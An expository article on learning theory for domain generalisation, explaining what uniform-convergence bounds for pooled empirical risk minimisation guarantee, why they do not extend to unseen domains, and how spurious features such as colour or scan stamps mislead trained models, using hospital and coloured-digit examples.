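# Domain generalisation: what uniform-convergence bounds for pooled training guarantee, and which other guarantees exist

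## Domains, risk and four meanings of good performance on a new domain

Domain generalisation is the problem of learning, from several labelled sources of data, a predictor that should work on a new source that contributed no training data. The sources may be hospitals, cameras or writing styles. The simplest approach is to pool all the data and choose the predictor with the lowest average error. Classical learning theory explains why this works for new cases from the same sources, but does not cover new sources. Yet pooled training often does about as well on new sources as methods built for the purpose. This finding led Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) to ask, in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, whether any general method could do much better. Any guarantee about a new source depends first on what "doing well" there means, and the literature uses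 at least four meanings.

### The setting

Suppose that four hospitals supply patient records for a diagnostic model, and a fifth hospital, which supplied none, then uses it. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, point out that a scoring rule from one medical centre can be much less accurate at another, because staff collect specimens differently or use other batches of chemicals, or because patients' diets, environmental exposures and genes differ. Medical researchers call this the Harvard-Stanford problem, because each university's predictor can have higher error on the other's patients than on its own. The problem matters most for rural populations that have no research centre nearby to build a model for them.

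A domain is a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). Here x is the input, a patient's scan and laboratory values, and y is the label, ill or healthy. Each hospital is one domain. A predictor f turns an input into a guess f(x), and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the guess against the truth; the zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f on P is its expected loss:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) ∼ P.

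With zero-one loss, risk is simply the error rate.

Nobody knows P, so the risk can't be computed directly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) replaces it with the average loss on a training sample and picks the predictor that minimises this average. Without some limit on the candidates, this can fail badly. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a predictor that stores the training examples. In the hospital case, it would repeat the recorded diagnosis for any patient in the sample and answer "healthy" for everyone else. Its training error is zero, but if half of all patients are ill and no two have identical records, it is wrong about half of the new ones. The usual remedy is to fix in advance a hypothesis class, the set of predictors from which ERM may choose.

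Now let there be n training domains P₁, …, Pₙ with m examples from each (n = 4 in the hospital case). Pooled training is ERM on all nm examples together, ignoring which domain each came from. What such data sample is the training mixture, the average of the training distributions:

P̄ = (P₁ + … + Pₙ) / n.

Drawing from P̄ means picking one of the four hospitals at random and then one of its patients. The fifth hospital does not contribute to P̄.

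Two further terms describe how the fifth hospital may differ. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If the four hospitals treat only adults, a child's record lies outside the support of the training mixture. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs differs between domains but the rule linking input to label stays the same. For example, the fifth hospital's patients may be older, but two patients with identical records have the same chance of being ill whichever hospital they attend. A new batch of chemicals that raises every laboratory reading would break this assumption, since the same number on the record would then mean something else. The assumption can still hold if the fifth hospital treats only children, even though the adult records may tell us nothing about them.

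Many theorems also assume that the training domains and the new domain are drawn independently from a meta-distribution Q, which is a distribution over domains. Under this assumption, the four hospitals are a random sample of hospitals, just as the patients are a random sample within each hospital.

### Neighbouring problems

In ordinary supervised learning, the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Domain generalisation and its neighbouring problems drop that assumption. They differ in how much data the new domain supplies, which is one of the criteria that *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) uses to sort the field. If the fifth hospital sends some records with diagnoses, the problem is transfer learning. If it sends records without diagnoses, the problem is domain adaptation as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution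 Data* (2025) defines it, though other writers also count the case with a few labels as adaptation. If it sends nothing, the problem is domain generalisation.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places two methods between adaptation and generalisation. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to unlabelled cases from the new domain. Marginal transfer learning gives the predictor a summary of the new domain's inputs as well as the individual case, so the same scan can receive a different diagnosis at a different hospital. Both methods need a batch of the fifth hospital's patients at the time of use, but none during training.

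### Four targets

Pooled training aims directly at low risk on the training mixture:

R(f, P̄) = [R(f, P₁) + … + R(f, Pₙ)] / n ≤ ε.

This statement covers only new patients at the four hospitals. Even for them it is loose, since a mixture risk of 5% could mean a risk of 20% at one hospital and zero at the other three. In multi-distribution learning, a separate field, the goal is low risk on each training domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) note in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that this goal still concerns domains the learner has already observed.

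The most common target for unseen domains is low average risk over them:

E[R(f, P)] ≤ ε, with P ∼ Q.

The quantity on the left is the transfer risk, in the terminology of Gouk and colleagues. A good average leaves room for terrible results at some hospitals, so a stricter target asks for low risk on nearly every new domain:

Pr[R(f, P) > τ] ≤ γ, with P ∼ Q.

Here τ is the highest acceptable error rate and γ is the share of domains on which the error may exceed τ. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) pursue the same goal by fixing γ and looking for the predictor with the smallest τ.

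The last target needs no meta-distribution. It is low risk on every domain in a stated set U:

max R(f, P) ≤ τ, over all P in U.

How interesting a theorem of this type is depends on which domains U contains. If U contains all distributions, the target cannot be met, because for any f there is a domain in which every label is the opposite of f's answer. Eastwood and colleagues note more generally that the worst case is unsolvable without restrictions on how domains may differ.

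A simple case from Dwork and colleagues shows how far apart these targets can be. A predictor with zero error on three quarters of the domains and 100% error on the rest has an average error of 25%. To see how this affects the choice between models, suppose that three quarters of hospitals stamp a scan exactly when the patient is ill, and the rest stamp it exactly when the patient is healthy. Predictor A uses only the stamp. Predictor B uses the lungs and misdiagnoses 30% of patients at every hospital.

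| Target | A (stamp) | B (lungs) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on the training mixture, if all four hospitals stamp the ill | 0% | 30% |
| Average risk over new hospitals | 25% | 30% |
| Share of new hospitals with risk above 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Highest risk at any hospital | 100% | 30% |

A is better on the first two rows and B on the last two. Given only these candidates and plenty of patients per hospital, pooled training picks A whenever at most one of the four training hospitals uses the reversed stamp, because A's risk on the mixture is then 0% or 25%. If hospitals are a random sample, that happens about 74% of the time. A is the right choice if the target is the fewest wrong diagnoses across the country, but a bad one if the target is a hospital with the reversed stamp, where it misdiagnoses every patient.

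Some of these targets imply others. If U contains every domain that Q can produce, low risk throughout U implies low risk on nearly every new domain, with γ = 0. Low risk on nearly every domain implies an average risk of at most τ + γ, because zero-one loss never exceeds 1. The converse is much weaker, since an average risk of ε implies only that at most a fraction ε/τ of domains have risk above τ, by Markov's inequality. This is a useful guarantee when the average is 0.3%, because at most 1% of hospitals can then have risk above 30%, but a weak one when the average is 25%, because up to 83% can. Low risk on the training mixture implies none of the other three targets without an assumption that relates the new domain to the training domains.

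### Two senses of consistency

In statistics, a learning procedure is consistent if the risk of the predictor it returns converges to the best achievable risk as the amount of data grows without limit. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a model performs consistently if its error is about the same at every hospital. A learned predictor's excess risk is the amount by which its risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class. For domain generalisation, the number of domains must grow as well. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) proves a consistency result for error in the limit of many domains and large samples from each, including the unlabelled sample from the new domain.

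The two senses can conflict. Given enough hospitals, a procedure that is statistically consistent for average risk and can choose only between A and B must select A, even though A's results are as uneven as possible.

Statistical consistency is also a weak guarantee on its own. The number of examples it requires may depend on the unknown distribution, so nobody can tell beforehand whether a given dataset is large enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this weakness with a predictor that memorises its training examples. Although this predictor never generalises, it is consistent for every distribution when there are only countably many possible inputs, because every input of appreciable probability eventually appears in the training data.

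The fifth hospital should therefore check three things about any guarantee: which of the four targets it concerns, what it assumes about how the new hospital relates to the old ones, and whether it gives a useful number with four hospitals and a realistic number of patients. A correct bound can still be vacuous, for example if it only guarantees an error rate of "at most 140%".

### Measuring the capacity of a hypothesis class

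The numbers in these guarantees usually depend on how rich the hypothesis class is, and two measures of richness are common. The older is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Consider the rules that classify a patient as ill when blood oxygen is below some threshold. A single patient at 91% can be labelled ill with a threshold of 95% or healthy with a threshold of 88%. For two patients at 90% and 96%, no threshold labels the first healthy and the second ill. The VC dimension of thresholds is therefore 1. Rules that classify a patient as ill when a reading falls inside some interval have dimension 2, because they can label any two distinct points in every way but cannot label the outer two of three points ill and the middle one healthy. In both cases the dimension equals the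 number of adjustable parameters, which is common but not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of sine-wave rules with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. The measure matters because a class that can label 2m points in every way is too flexible to learn from m of them. Whatever labels those m points have, some rule in the class fits them together with any labels on the rest.

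Rademacher complexity asks a related question about a particular sample: if coin flips replaced the true labels, how well could the best predictor in the class match them? Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, read a high value as a sign that the class is rich enough to pick up accidental patterns. With predictions and coin flips σᵢ both coded as +1 or −1, the formula is

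Rad = E[ max over f of (1/m) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₘf(xₘ)) ],

where the expectation runs over the coin flips. A class with a single predictor scores 0, since a fixed set of answers agrees with random flips only half the time on average. A class that can produce every labelling scores 1. For thresholds and two patients with different oxygen levels, three of the four coin-flip patterns admit a perfect match, worth 1 each. The remaining pattern, healthy at the lower level and ill at the higher, admits at best one right answer out of two, worth 0. The average is 0.75. With ten patients the complexity of the same class falls to about 0.42 and with a hundred to about 0.15, roughly in line with the 1/√m decline that Gouk and colleagues give for typical classes.

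## The uniform-convergence argument for pooled training

The classical reason to trust pooled training is uniform convergence. If the training error of every predictor in the class is simultaneously close to its true risk, then the predictor with the lowest training error has nearly the lowest true risk in the class.

Suppose that each of the n = 4 hospitals supplies m = 25,000 patient records, so the pool holds N = nm = 100,000 records, and that the hypothesis class F contains a million predictors. For now, we assume that every record is an independent draw from the training mixture P̄. The training error of a predictor f, written R̂(f), is the share of the N records that f gets wrong.

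### From one predictor to a million

Start with a single predictor f that somebody wrote down before any data arrived. On each record it scores 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and the chance of a 1 is R(f, P̄). Its training error is therefore an average of N independent scores whose expected value is the risk. The law of large numbers says that such an average converges to its expected value, but, as *Understanding Machine Learning* points out, it gives no information about the gap at any particular sample size. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 does:

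Pr[ |R̂(f) − R(f, P̄)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives 0.0043. If the predictor is wrong on 12% of the pooled records, its risk lies between about 11.6% and 12.4%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation applies to testing a finished model on data not used in its training.

This simple calculation fails for ERM, which does not choose its predictor in advance. If a thousand predictors each guess the diagnoses of ten patients by coin flip, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. ERM would then select a predictor with a training error of zero and a true risk of 50%. Hoeffding's inequality is correct for each predictor separately, since each one rarely has a training error far below its true risk, but a search over many predictors tends to find one that does. The predictor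 that memorises its training records is the extreme case.

The repair is to ask for a sample that misleads about no predictor at all. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a fact known as the union bound. Applied to all the predictors in F, it gives

Pr[ some f in F has |R̂(f) − R(f, P̄)| > ε ] ≤ 2|F| exp(−2Nε²).

Call the tolerated failure probability δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve:

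ε = √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2N) ).

With a million predictors and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5 and ε is about 0.0094. So with 95% confidence, the training error of every predictor is within 0.94 percentage points of its risk on the mixture. The gap is 0.43 points for a single predictor and would be only 1.1 points for a billion, because the bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Halving the gap takes four times as many records. The bound is also loose, because it adds up the predictors' probabilities of having a large gap as if no two could have one on the same sample, though similar predictors usually do.

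What remains is to get from small gaps to a good choice. Let f̂ be the predictor that ERM returns and f* the one with the lowest risk on the mixture. If every gap is at most ε, then

R(f̂, P̄) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε, because the gap for f̂ is at most ε,

R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε, because no predictor has a lower training error than f̂,

R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*, P̄) + 2ε, because the gap for f* is at most ε.

The excess risk of ERM is therefore at most 2ε, or about 0.019 in the example. The last line concerns only f*, which does not depend on the sample, so the single-predictor gap of 0.0043 can replace ε there. This lowers the bound to about 0.014 at the same confidence.

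### Infinite classes

Most useful classes are infinite, and the formula gives no finite bound for them. For example, a linear rule that weighs 20 laboratory values against a cut-off has 21 adjustable numbers, each of which can take any value. The textbook's discretization trick is a crude way around this. It assumes that a computer stores each number in 64 bits, so the class has at most 2 to the power of 64 × 21 members. With 100,000 records, this gives a gap of about 0.068. This figure is usable, but it depends on the number format, which is unrelated to medicine.

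Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, found a better way to count. Uniform convergence was already known for one special class: Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved it in the 1930s for events of the form "the reading is at most a", which are the thresholds of the blood-oxygen example. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had general results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before the full proofs appeared. They count the different ways in which the class can label a given set of points, however many predictors it contains. The growth function G(r) is the largest such number over all sets of r points. For thresholds it is r + 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. They proved that only two kinds of growth are possible. Either G(r) equals 2ʳ for every r, or some polynomial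 in r bounds it. The second case is exactly that of a finite VC dimension. Their bound, for N of at least 2/ε², is

Pr[ some f in F has |R̂(f) − R(f, P̄)| > ε ] ≤ 4 G(2N) exp(−Nε²/8).

This bound has the same form as the one for finite classes, with G(2N) in place of the number of predictors. The 2N comes from an imaginary second sample of the same size. If some predictor's training error is more than ε from its risk, then with probability at least one half its error on the second sample differs from its training error by at least ε/2. This comparison involves only 2N records, on which the class has at most G(2N) distinct behaviours, so the union bound applies again. For each behaviour, a random shuffle of the 2N records rarely puts many more errors in one half than in the other. When the VC dimension is finite, the bound is at most a polynomial in N times a shrinking exponential, so it goes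 to zero and uniform convergence holds for every distribution.

A finite VC dimension is also necessary. For two-label problems with zero-one loss, it is equivalent both to uniform convergence over all distributions and to the success of ERM over all distributions (the textbook's "fundamental theorem").

Later proofs improved the constants. Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, derives a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

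R(f, P̄) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 2d ln(eN/d) / N ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

Linear rules on 20 laboratory values have d = 21, which gives a gap of about 0.067 with 100,000 records. The 1971 constants, as Mohri restates them, give 0.13. Mohri also presents a lower bound due to Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett, which shows that for any learning algorithm there is a distribution on which the excess risk exceeds √(d/(320N)) with probability at least 1/64. In the example this is about 0.0008, which leaves much room to improve the constants, but the lower bound rules out improving the dependence on √(d/N). For large neural networks, d is so big that the upper bound exceeds 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trace this problem in some cases to uniform convergence itself.

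The VC dimension prepares for the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity looks at the points that the distribution actually produces, and the corresponding bound, which goes back to work such as Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, can be much tighter. In Mohri's form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

R(f, P̄) ≤ R̂(f) + Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ),

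where Rad is the class's Rademacher complexity averaged over samples of size N. For blood-oxygen thresholds and 100,000 patients, Rad is at most about 0.005 and the whole gap about 0.009. The VC bound for the same class gives 0.020.

The proof first shows that the largest gap in the class stays close to its average. This follows from McDiarmid's inequality, because changing one record moves the largest gap by at most 1/N. The proof then bounds the average by pairing each record with a fresh one and swapping the two or not according to a coin flip, which is where the random signs come from. Bartlett and Mendelson also show that a single sample is enough to estimate the complexity accurately. But computing the estimate requires fitting the class to random labels as well as possible, which is computationally hard for most interesting classes.

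### What the pooled error estimates

So far we have assumed that each record is drawn independently from the mixture. Real pools are rarely built that way. More often each hospital contributes a fixed number of records, here 25,000, so the records do not all have the same distribution.

The argument survives this change. Hoeffding's inequality, as MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it, asks only that the variables be independent and bounded. They may have different distributions, and the inequality then keeps their average close to the average of their expected values. For the pool this is

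E[R̂(f)] = [m R(f, P₁) + … + m R(f, Pₙ)] / (nm) = R(f, P̄).

The expected training error is again the risk on the training mixture, so the union bound and the three-line proof go through with the same numbers. The Rademacher bound carries over too, because McDiarmid's inequality also needs only independence and each record can swap places with a fresh one from its own hospital. (The 1971 proof shuffles all 2N records together, which would mix the hospitals, so it does not carry over as it stands.)

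The formula still requires the records to be independent. If the 25,000 records are ten scans of each of 2,500 patients, they carry less information than 25,000 independent records would.

The textbook sets a related case as an exercise, in which some rule in the class determines every label, so zero training error is possible. The chance that some predictor fits all N records perfectly and still has an average risk above ε is at most |F| exp(−Nε), even when every record comes from a different distribution. For the million predictors, this gives an average risk of at most 0.017%, again with 95% confidence. This guarantee is very strong, but it still applies to the average of the distributions that supplied the data.

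If the hospitals contribute unequal numbers of records, the average weights each hospital's risk by its share of the records. A hospital with 5,000 of the 100,000 records has a weight of 5%, so a predictor could misdiagnose every patient there and still have a pooled risk of 5%.

The textbook's derivation ties the guarantee to the training distribution in a single step, where it equates the expected loss on an example with the risk on D, the distribution the example comes from. Hoeffding's inequality shows only that an average is likely to be close to *its own* expected value. It is a separate premise that this expected value is also the risk where the model will be used. The premise holds when training and evaluation data share a distribution, or at least give the predictor the same risk. The first and last lines of the three-line proof depend on this premise. The middle line compares only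 training errors, so it holds wherever the model is used. If P₅, the distribution of the fifth hospital, replaces P̄, the middle line still holds but the other two are no longer justified, however large N is.

The argument is hard to improve on for the target it addresses. It assumes nothing about the four distributions. The hospitals may differ by any amount, and even attach opposite labels to identical records, because the argument compares the trained predictor with the best predictor in the class, however bad that is. This is an advantage over results that assume covariate shift.

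The hospitals can also calculate the bound before anybody uses the model, because the training error comes from the data and the gap depends only on N, δ and the size or VC dimension of the class. They must fix the class before looking at the data, since trimming it afterwards to the predictors that did well brings back the problem of the thousand coin-flippers.

Pooled training is consistent for the mixture. As the same four hospitals each contribute more patients, the gap goes to zero and ERM's risk approaches the best in the class. The number of hospitals stays at four, however, and applying the same tools to whole domains instead of records would require the hospitals themselves to be a random sample.

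### Error at a single training hospital

Even the hospitals that supplied data get only an indirect guarantee from all this. Risks cannot be negative, so the mixture risk is at least 1/n times the risk at any one of the n hospitals. Turned round, this says

R(f, Pⱼ) ≤ n · R(f, P̄) for every training domain j.

The mixture risk alone gives no better bound, because a mixture risk of 5% could mean a risk of 20% at one hospital and zero at the other three. In practice the hospitals know the training error but not the risk. In the example with a million predictors, a pooled training error of 5% allows a mixture risk of up to 5.94%, and so a risk of up to 23.7% at a single hospital. The bound for a single hospital is n times the mixture risk, so it gets weaker as the pool includes more hospitals. With a hundred hospitals, a predictor with a mixture risk of 5% could be wrong about every patient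 at five of them.

ERM does not favour predictors that avoid such outcomes. Suppose the only candidates are predictor C, with a risk of 20% at the first hospital and zero elsewhere, and predictor D, with a risk of 6% everywhere. Their pooled risks are 5% and 6%, so with 100,000 records ERM picks C with probability above 95%.

The remedy is to keep the records apart and apply uniform convergence to each hospital separately. Each sample now has only m records, and the union bound must cover every pair of a predictor and a hospital:

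ε = √( ln(2n|F|/δ) / (2m) ).

For four hospitals with 25,000 records each, this comes to about 0.019, so with 95% confidence every predictor's error at each hospital is within 1.9 percentage points of its observed error there. The gap is twice as wide as for the pool, mainly because each sample is a quarter of the size, but the bound no longer has the factor of n. Predictor C would show an error of at least 18% in the first hospital's own data. For a class of VC dimension d, Dwork and colleagues give a required sample size of order (d + ln(n/δ))/ε² per domain.

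The learner can act on the separate error rates by choosing the predictor whose highest training error at any hospital is lowest, which is D in the example. The same three-line proof works with the highest error in place of the average, so the chosen predictor's risk at its worst training hospital is within 2ε, about 0.039, of the lowest worst-hospital risk that any predictor in the class achieves. This is the goal of multi-distribution learning. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, lists fairness between population groups among its uses, since a good average can also hide poor predictions for a minority group.

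Drawing equal samples from every domain is an inefficient way to get this guarantee. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) puts the total at more than the order of n ln|F|/ε² examples, since each domain has to supply enough data to learn from on its own. The known lower bound for a class of VC dimension d is much smaller, of order (d + n)/ε². For linear rules on 20 laboratory values and a hundred hospitals, the two figures are 2,100/ε² and 121/ε², leaving constants and logarithms aside.

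A learner can need fewer records if it samples adaptively, drawing more from the hospitals where its current predictions do badly. Peng concludes that learning for several distributions is no harder than learning for one in terms of the number of examples needed. The maximum in all these results is taken over the distributions on the list, so it doesn't include a hospital that supplied no records.

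## Why the guarantee does not reach an unseen domain

The fifth hospital can differ from the other four in ways that their data cannot show. Its patients may have records unlike any in the pool, or the same record may call for a different prediction there. In either case, a model trained on the pooled data can satisfy every bound derived so far and still predict badly at the fifth hospital.

### Inputs outside the training support

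Suppose that the four training hospitals treat only adults and the fifth treats only children. Now imagine two possible worlds that are identical for adults. In world A, some rule g gives the right diagnosis for every child. In world B, the right diagnosis for every child is the opposite of g's answer.

All the training records come from adults, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. Any learner therefore returns the same predictor f̂ in both or, if it makes random choices, the same distribution of predictors. Whatever f̂ answers for a particular child, it is wrong in exactly one of the worlds. Its error rates on children in the two worlds therefore satisfy

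R_A(f̂) + R_B(f̂) = 1.

This holds for every training sample, so it also holds on average over samples. The learner's expected error rate is therefore one half or more in at least one of the worlds. The argument does not depend on the number of records N, so the bound is the same for a billion adult records as for ten. If children make up only a share q of the fifth hospital's patients, the two error rates sum to at least q, so one of them is at least q/2.

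An assumption of covariate shift does not help, because it can hold in both worlds. Children's records without diagnoses don't help either, since they too look the same in both worlds. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a stronger result by Ben-David and colleagues, which shows that a learner's error can exceed one half with high probability even when covariate shift holds and the inputs of the two domains are close by the theory's measure of divergence.

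World B may seem far-fetched, and a small hypothesis class could exclude it. But a small class is not enough protection, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. Take any three different yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of inputs. On each input at least two of the three give the same answer, so some pair of rules must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training distribution produces only those inputs, the labels cannot show which rule of the pair is correct. Yang and colleagues consider a test distribution that can produce every input. They show that some training distribution then defeats every learner: whatever the sample size, the class contains a true rule for which the learner's error exceeds a fixed positive level with probability at least one half. (That level may be far below 50%, because the two rules may differ on only a few inputs.)

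For such a class, with three predictors and 100,000 records, uniform convergence guarantees with 95% confidence that every training error is within half a percentage point of the risk on the mixture. The difficulty lies in which inputs the training data contain. To exclude one of the two worlds, we need a structural assumption, such as that one linear rule covers both adults and children.

### Familiar inputs with a changed meaning

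A predictor can also fail in a new domain where every input is familiar. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a coloured-digits benchmark built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so digit shape matches the final label 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured, with green standing for 0 and red for 1. The colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

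With equal amounts of data from the two training domains, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pool. A predictor that uses only colour therefore has a pooled error of 15%, compared with 25% for one that uses only shape. A predictor that uses both might do better than either and rely less on colour.

The best predictor on the mixture follows colour every time and has an error of 15%. Adding shape does not improve on this. The odds in favour of the label that colour indicates are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, and the odds in favour of the label that shape indicates are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. These odds can be multiplied because the two labels are about equally common and the features are independent given the label. When the features indicate different labels, the combined odds are 5.7/3, or about 1.9 to 1, in favour of the label that colour indicates. When they indicate the same label,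 following colour already gives that label.

| | Training: share of images | Training: colour is right | Test: share of images | Test: colour is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour indicate the same label | 67.5% | 94% | 30% | 25% |
| They indicate different labels | 32.5% | 65% | 70% | 4% |

In the test domain this predictor is wrong 90% of the time, whereas one that used only shape would be wrong 25% of the time. Every combination of shape and colour occurs in training, but the relation between input and label changes in the test domain, so the covariate-shift assumption does not hold.

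The bound on the mixture still holds. Two yes-or-no features allow 16 predictors. With 25,000 images from each training domain, we can be 95% confident that all 16 have training errors within 0.8 percentage points of their risk on the mixture. With a hundred times as many images, that margin falls to 0.08 points, which only makes it more certain that ERM will choose colour.

Keeping the domains separate and minimising the highest training error among them protected the individual training hospitals, but it does not help here. It still chooses colour over shape, because colour's highest training error is 20% and shape's is 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the worst training risk is equivalent, under regularity conditions, to minimising some weighted average of the training risks. In this example, colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time under any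 weighting of the two domains, so it always beats shape. Some methods reject colour because its reliability differs between the training domains, but pooling discards that information.

Neural networks give results close to the calculated ones. Arjovsky and colleagues report that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The training accuracy is above the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. The test accuracy is above 10%, so the network used shape to some extent. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain.

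### Shortcuts despite a fully reliable feature

Colour is worth using in this benchmark only because some labels are flipped. Without the flips, shape would always predict the label correctly, and ERM over the 16 predictors would choose it. Yet networks often rely on an image's background even when the object's shape fully determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, set out to explain why.

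They study tasks that should be easy. In every domain, an invariant feature has the same distribution and predicts the label perfectly. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the invariant feature given the label. Each input lists the two features separately. The predictors are linear rules trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, the separating rule that stays as far as possible from the nearest training point. Equivalently, this classifier has the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

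In the simplest such task, the invariant feature also takes only two values, and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature completely. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why classifiers trained in practice still use the spurious feature.

**Geometric skew.** Suppose that a lung score is positive for every ill patient and negative for every healthy one. A stamp on the scan, coded +2 or −2, matches the diagnosis for all but a small minority of patients. The lung scores closest to zero are +1 and −1 in the majority, but +5 and −5 in the minority, which happens to include no hard cases because it has so few patients. The max-margin classifier is the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every patient a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A rule that ignores the stamp needs a weight of 1 on the lung score, so its sum is 1. The max-margin classifier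 instead puts a weight of 1/3 on the lung score and 1/3 on the stamp, for a sum of about 0.22. At a hospital where the stamp is reversed, it misdiagnoses every patient whose lung score is between −2 and +2.

The mechanism requires that a small group be easier to fit than a large one. Nagarajan and colleagues found this for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs: the weights needed to fit the data grew with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases. In their theorem, κ is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone divided by the size needed to fit all the data, in both cases without the spurious feature. If the spurious feature is coded ±1, its weight in the max-margin classifier lies between 1 − 2√κ and 1/κ − 1, ignoring small correction terms. If κ is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the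 feature moves a score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify a point whose score was 1. If κ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

The same reasoning led them to find failures in neural networks. They added a line to CIFAR-10 images whose colour matched the correct class in half of the training images and one of the other nine classes in the rest. When the test images lacked this correlation, accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more. In another experiment, they tinted 99.9% of their cat and dog training pictures blue and the rest green. Accuracy on green pictures fell by roughly 20% or more, even though colour and label were unrelated. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were green.

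**Statistical skew.** The second mechanism appears even where the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, because gradient descent takes extremely long to get there. Let both features take the values ±1, and let the spurious one match the label in a share p of the data. Early in training every record has about the same influence, so the spurious weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1. Later the errors shrink, and so do the corrections. With an exponential loss and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the problem exactly. After training time t, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight is

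ln(u/v) / ln(uv), where u = 1 + 2pt and v = 1 + 2(1 − p)t.

For p = 0.9, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. The ratio falls only because the invariant weight keeps growing, while the spurious weight never shrinks. Their general theorem shows that the spurious share of the score also decays like 1/ln t on any easy task without geometric skew, and that it decays more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In this small example, the leftover weight causes no errors as long as the spurious feature keeps its size. At t = 10,000, that feature would have to be about eight times as strong at test as in training to overturn a prediction.

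To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one in which the spurious feature matched the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, yet the network trained on the enlarged set was more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than the one trained on the balanced set. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 gave the same result, but even the network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust, so the two skews probably do not fully explain this vulnerability in neural networks.

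For linear rules on easy tasks, the two skews may be the only causes of the reliance, since Nagarajan and colleagues also show that it disappears when both skews do. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where the reliable feature is harder to learn. A two-layer network must detect whether two of its d inputs differ, and a third input matches the label in all but a share λ of the training examples. The paper proves that the network learns this shortcut first, and that the resulting confident predictions then suppress learning of the real rule. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens with about as many examples as would suffice to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. In simulations with a larger λ, the network learned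 the real rule but also kept the shortcut.

There is similar evidence from larger networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that a standard image network learned the background of bird pictures much faster than the birds. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links larger gradient steps to less reliance on spurious features. The uniform-convergence bound does not reflect these effects, because it is the same for every predictor in the class with zero training error, whether that predictor uses the lungs alone or the lungs and the stamp.

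### A missing guarantee is not a failure

The bound on the mixture does not apply to new domains, but pooled training can still do well there. In a coloured-digits domain where colour agrees with the label 95% of the time, the pooled predictor has an error of 5%, far lower than that of a predictor that uses shape. A learner that happens to return g makes no errors on children in world A. The two-worlds argument rules out a guarantee that covers both worlds, but we cannot use it to determine which world is real.

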